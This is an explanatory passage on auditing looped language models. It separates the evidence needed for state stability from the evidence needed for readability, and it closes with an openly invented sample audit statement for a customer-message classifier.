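The public argument is about whether people can read what happens inside the loop, which is independent of whether the loop is dynamically stable. A unit that adds 1 to itself at every step is easy to read as a counter, but it never settles. Conversely, suppose we apply a random rotation to the state vector of a network that does settle, and change the update map and readout to match. The outputs and the eigenvalues at every fixed point stay the same, but a table of what each unit represented becomes useless.

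Stability and readability therefore need different evidence. An auditor can test stability by running extra loops, disturbing the state and computing eigenvalues. To test readability, the auditor has to translate a state into a specific statement, such as "the model has chosen option B", then change that part of the state and check that the output changes as predicted. The finding that three of four open looped models settle is no evidence that anyone can read their states, and it does not show that Astra settles.

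Once a model's state has settled, running the model for more loops adds almost no useful computation. But this does not limit what a developer could achieve by training a new model to use more loops before it settles.

An auditor who can see only Astra's outputs can measure how often its answers or written reasoning fail a test. The outputs do not show how many loops it runs, whether its state settles or what the state contains. To learn this, the auditor would need the weights, or at least full loop-by-loop recordings that include disturbed runs.

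### A model audit statement

An audit statement should separate tests, proofs and open questions. The example below uses invented figures for an imaginary looped model that sorts customer messages into ten categories. Its conclusions follow from those figures.

The auditors had the weights and code of version 1.2. The model's state consists of one vector per token, which the repeated block updates while the message stays the same. The developer trained the model with 16 loops, and the product uses the same number. The auditors tested 3,000 messages drawn at random from last month's traffic, each with one random starting state. In every run, the category was the same at loop 128 as at loop 16. With 95 per cent confidence, the two would differ in no more than about 0.1 per cent of runs drawn in the same way. In the median run, each step was 0.8 times as long as the one before. For 40 of the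 messages, the auditors proved that no number of extra loops can change the category, assuming exact arithmetic. In these cases, the state at loop 16 is within 0.05 of a fixed point, and every state within that distance moves at least 20 per cent closer to it in each loop. Extra loops can therefore move the state at most 0.1 from its position at loop 16. Moving the state by one unit changes the gap between any two category scores by at most 10, so extra loops can change a gap by at most 1, and the top category leads by more than that in all 40 cases. The auditors do not know whether other starting states would lead to different categories, how the model responds to messages written to mislead it, or what its internal states represent. The results apply only to version 1.2 and need rechecking after any change to the weights or numerical precision.

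With full recordings but no weights, the auditors could still report the 3,000 runs and the step lengths, but they would have to delete the paragraph about the proof. With only outputs, they would have to leave out the step lengths too. They could report the comparison between loops 16 and 128 only if the developer let them change the number of loops, and they would have to trust the developer that the setting worked as intended.
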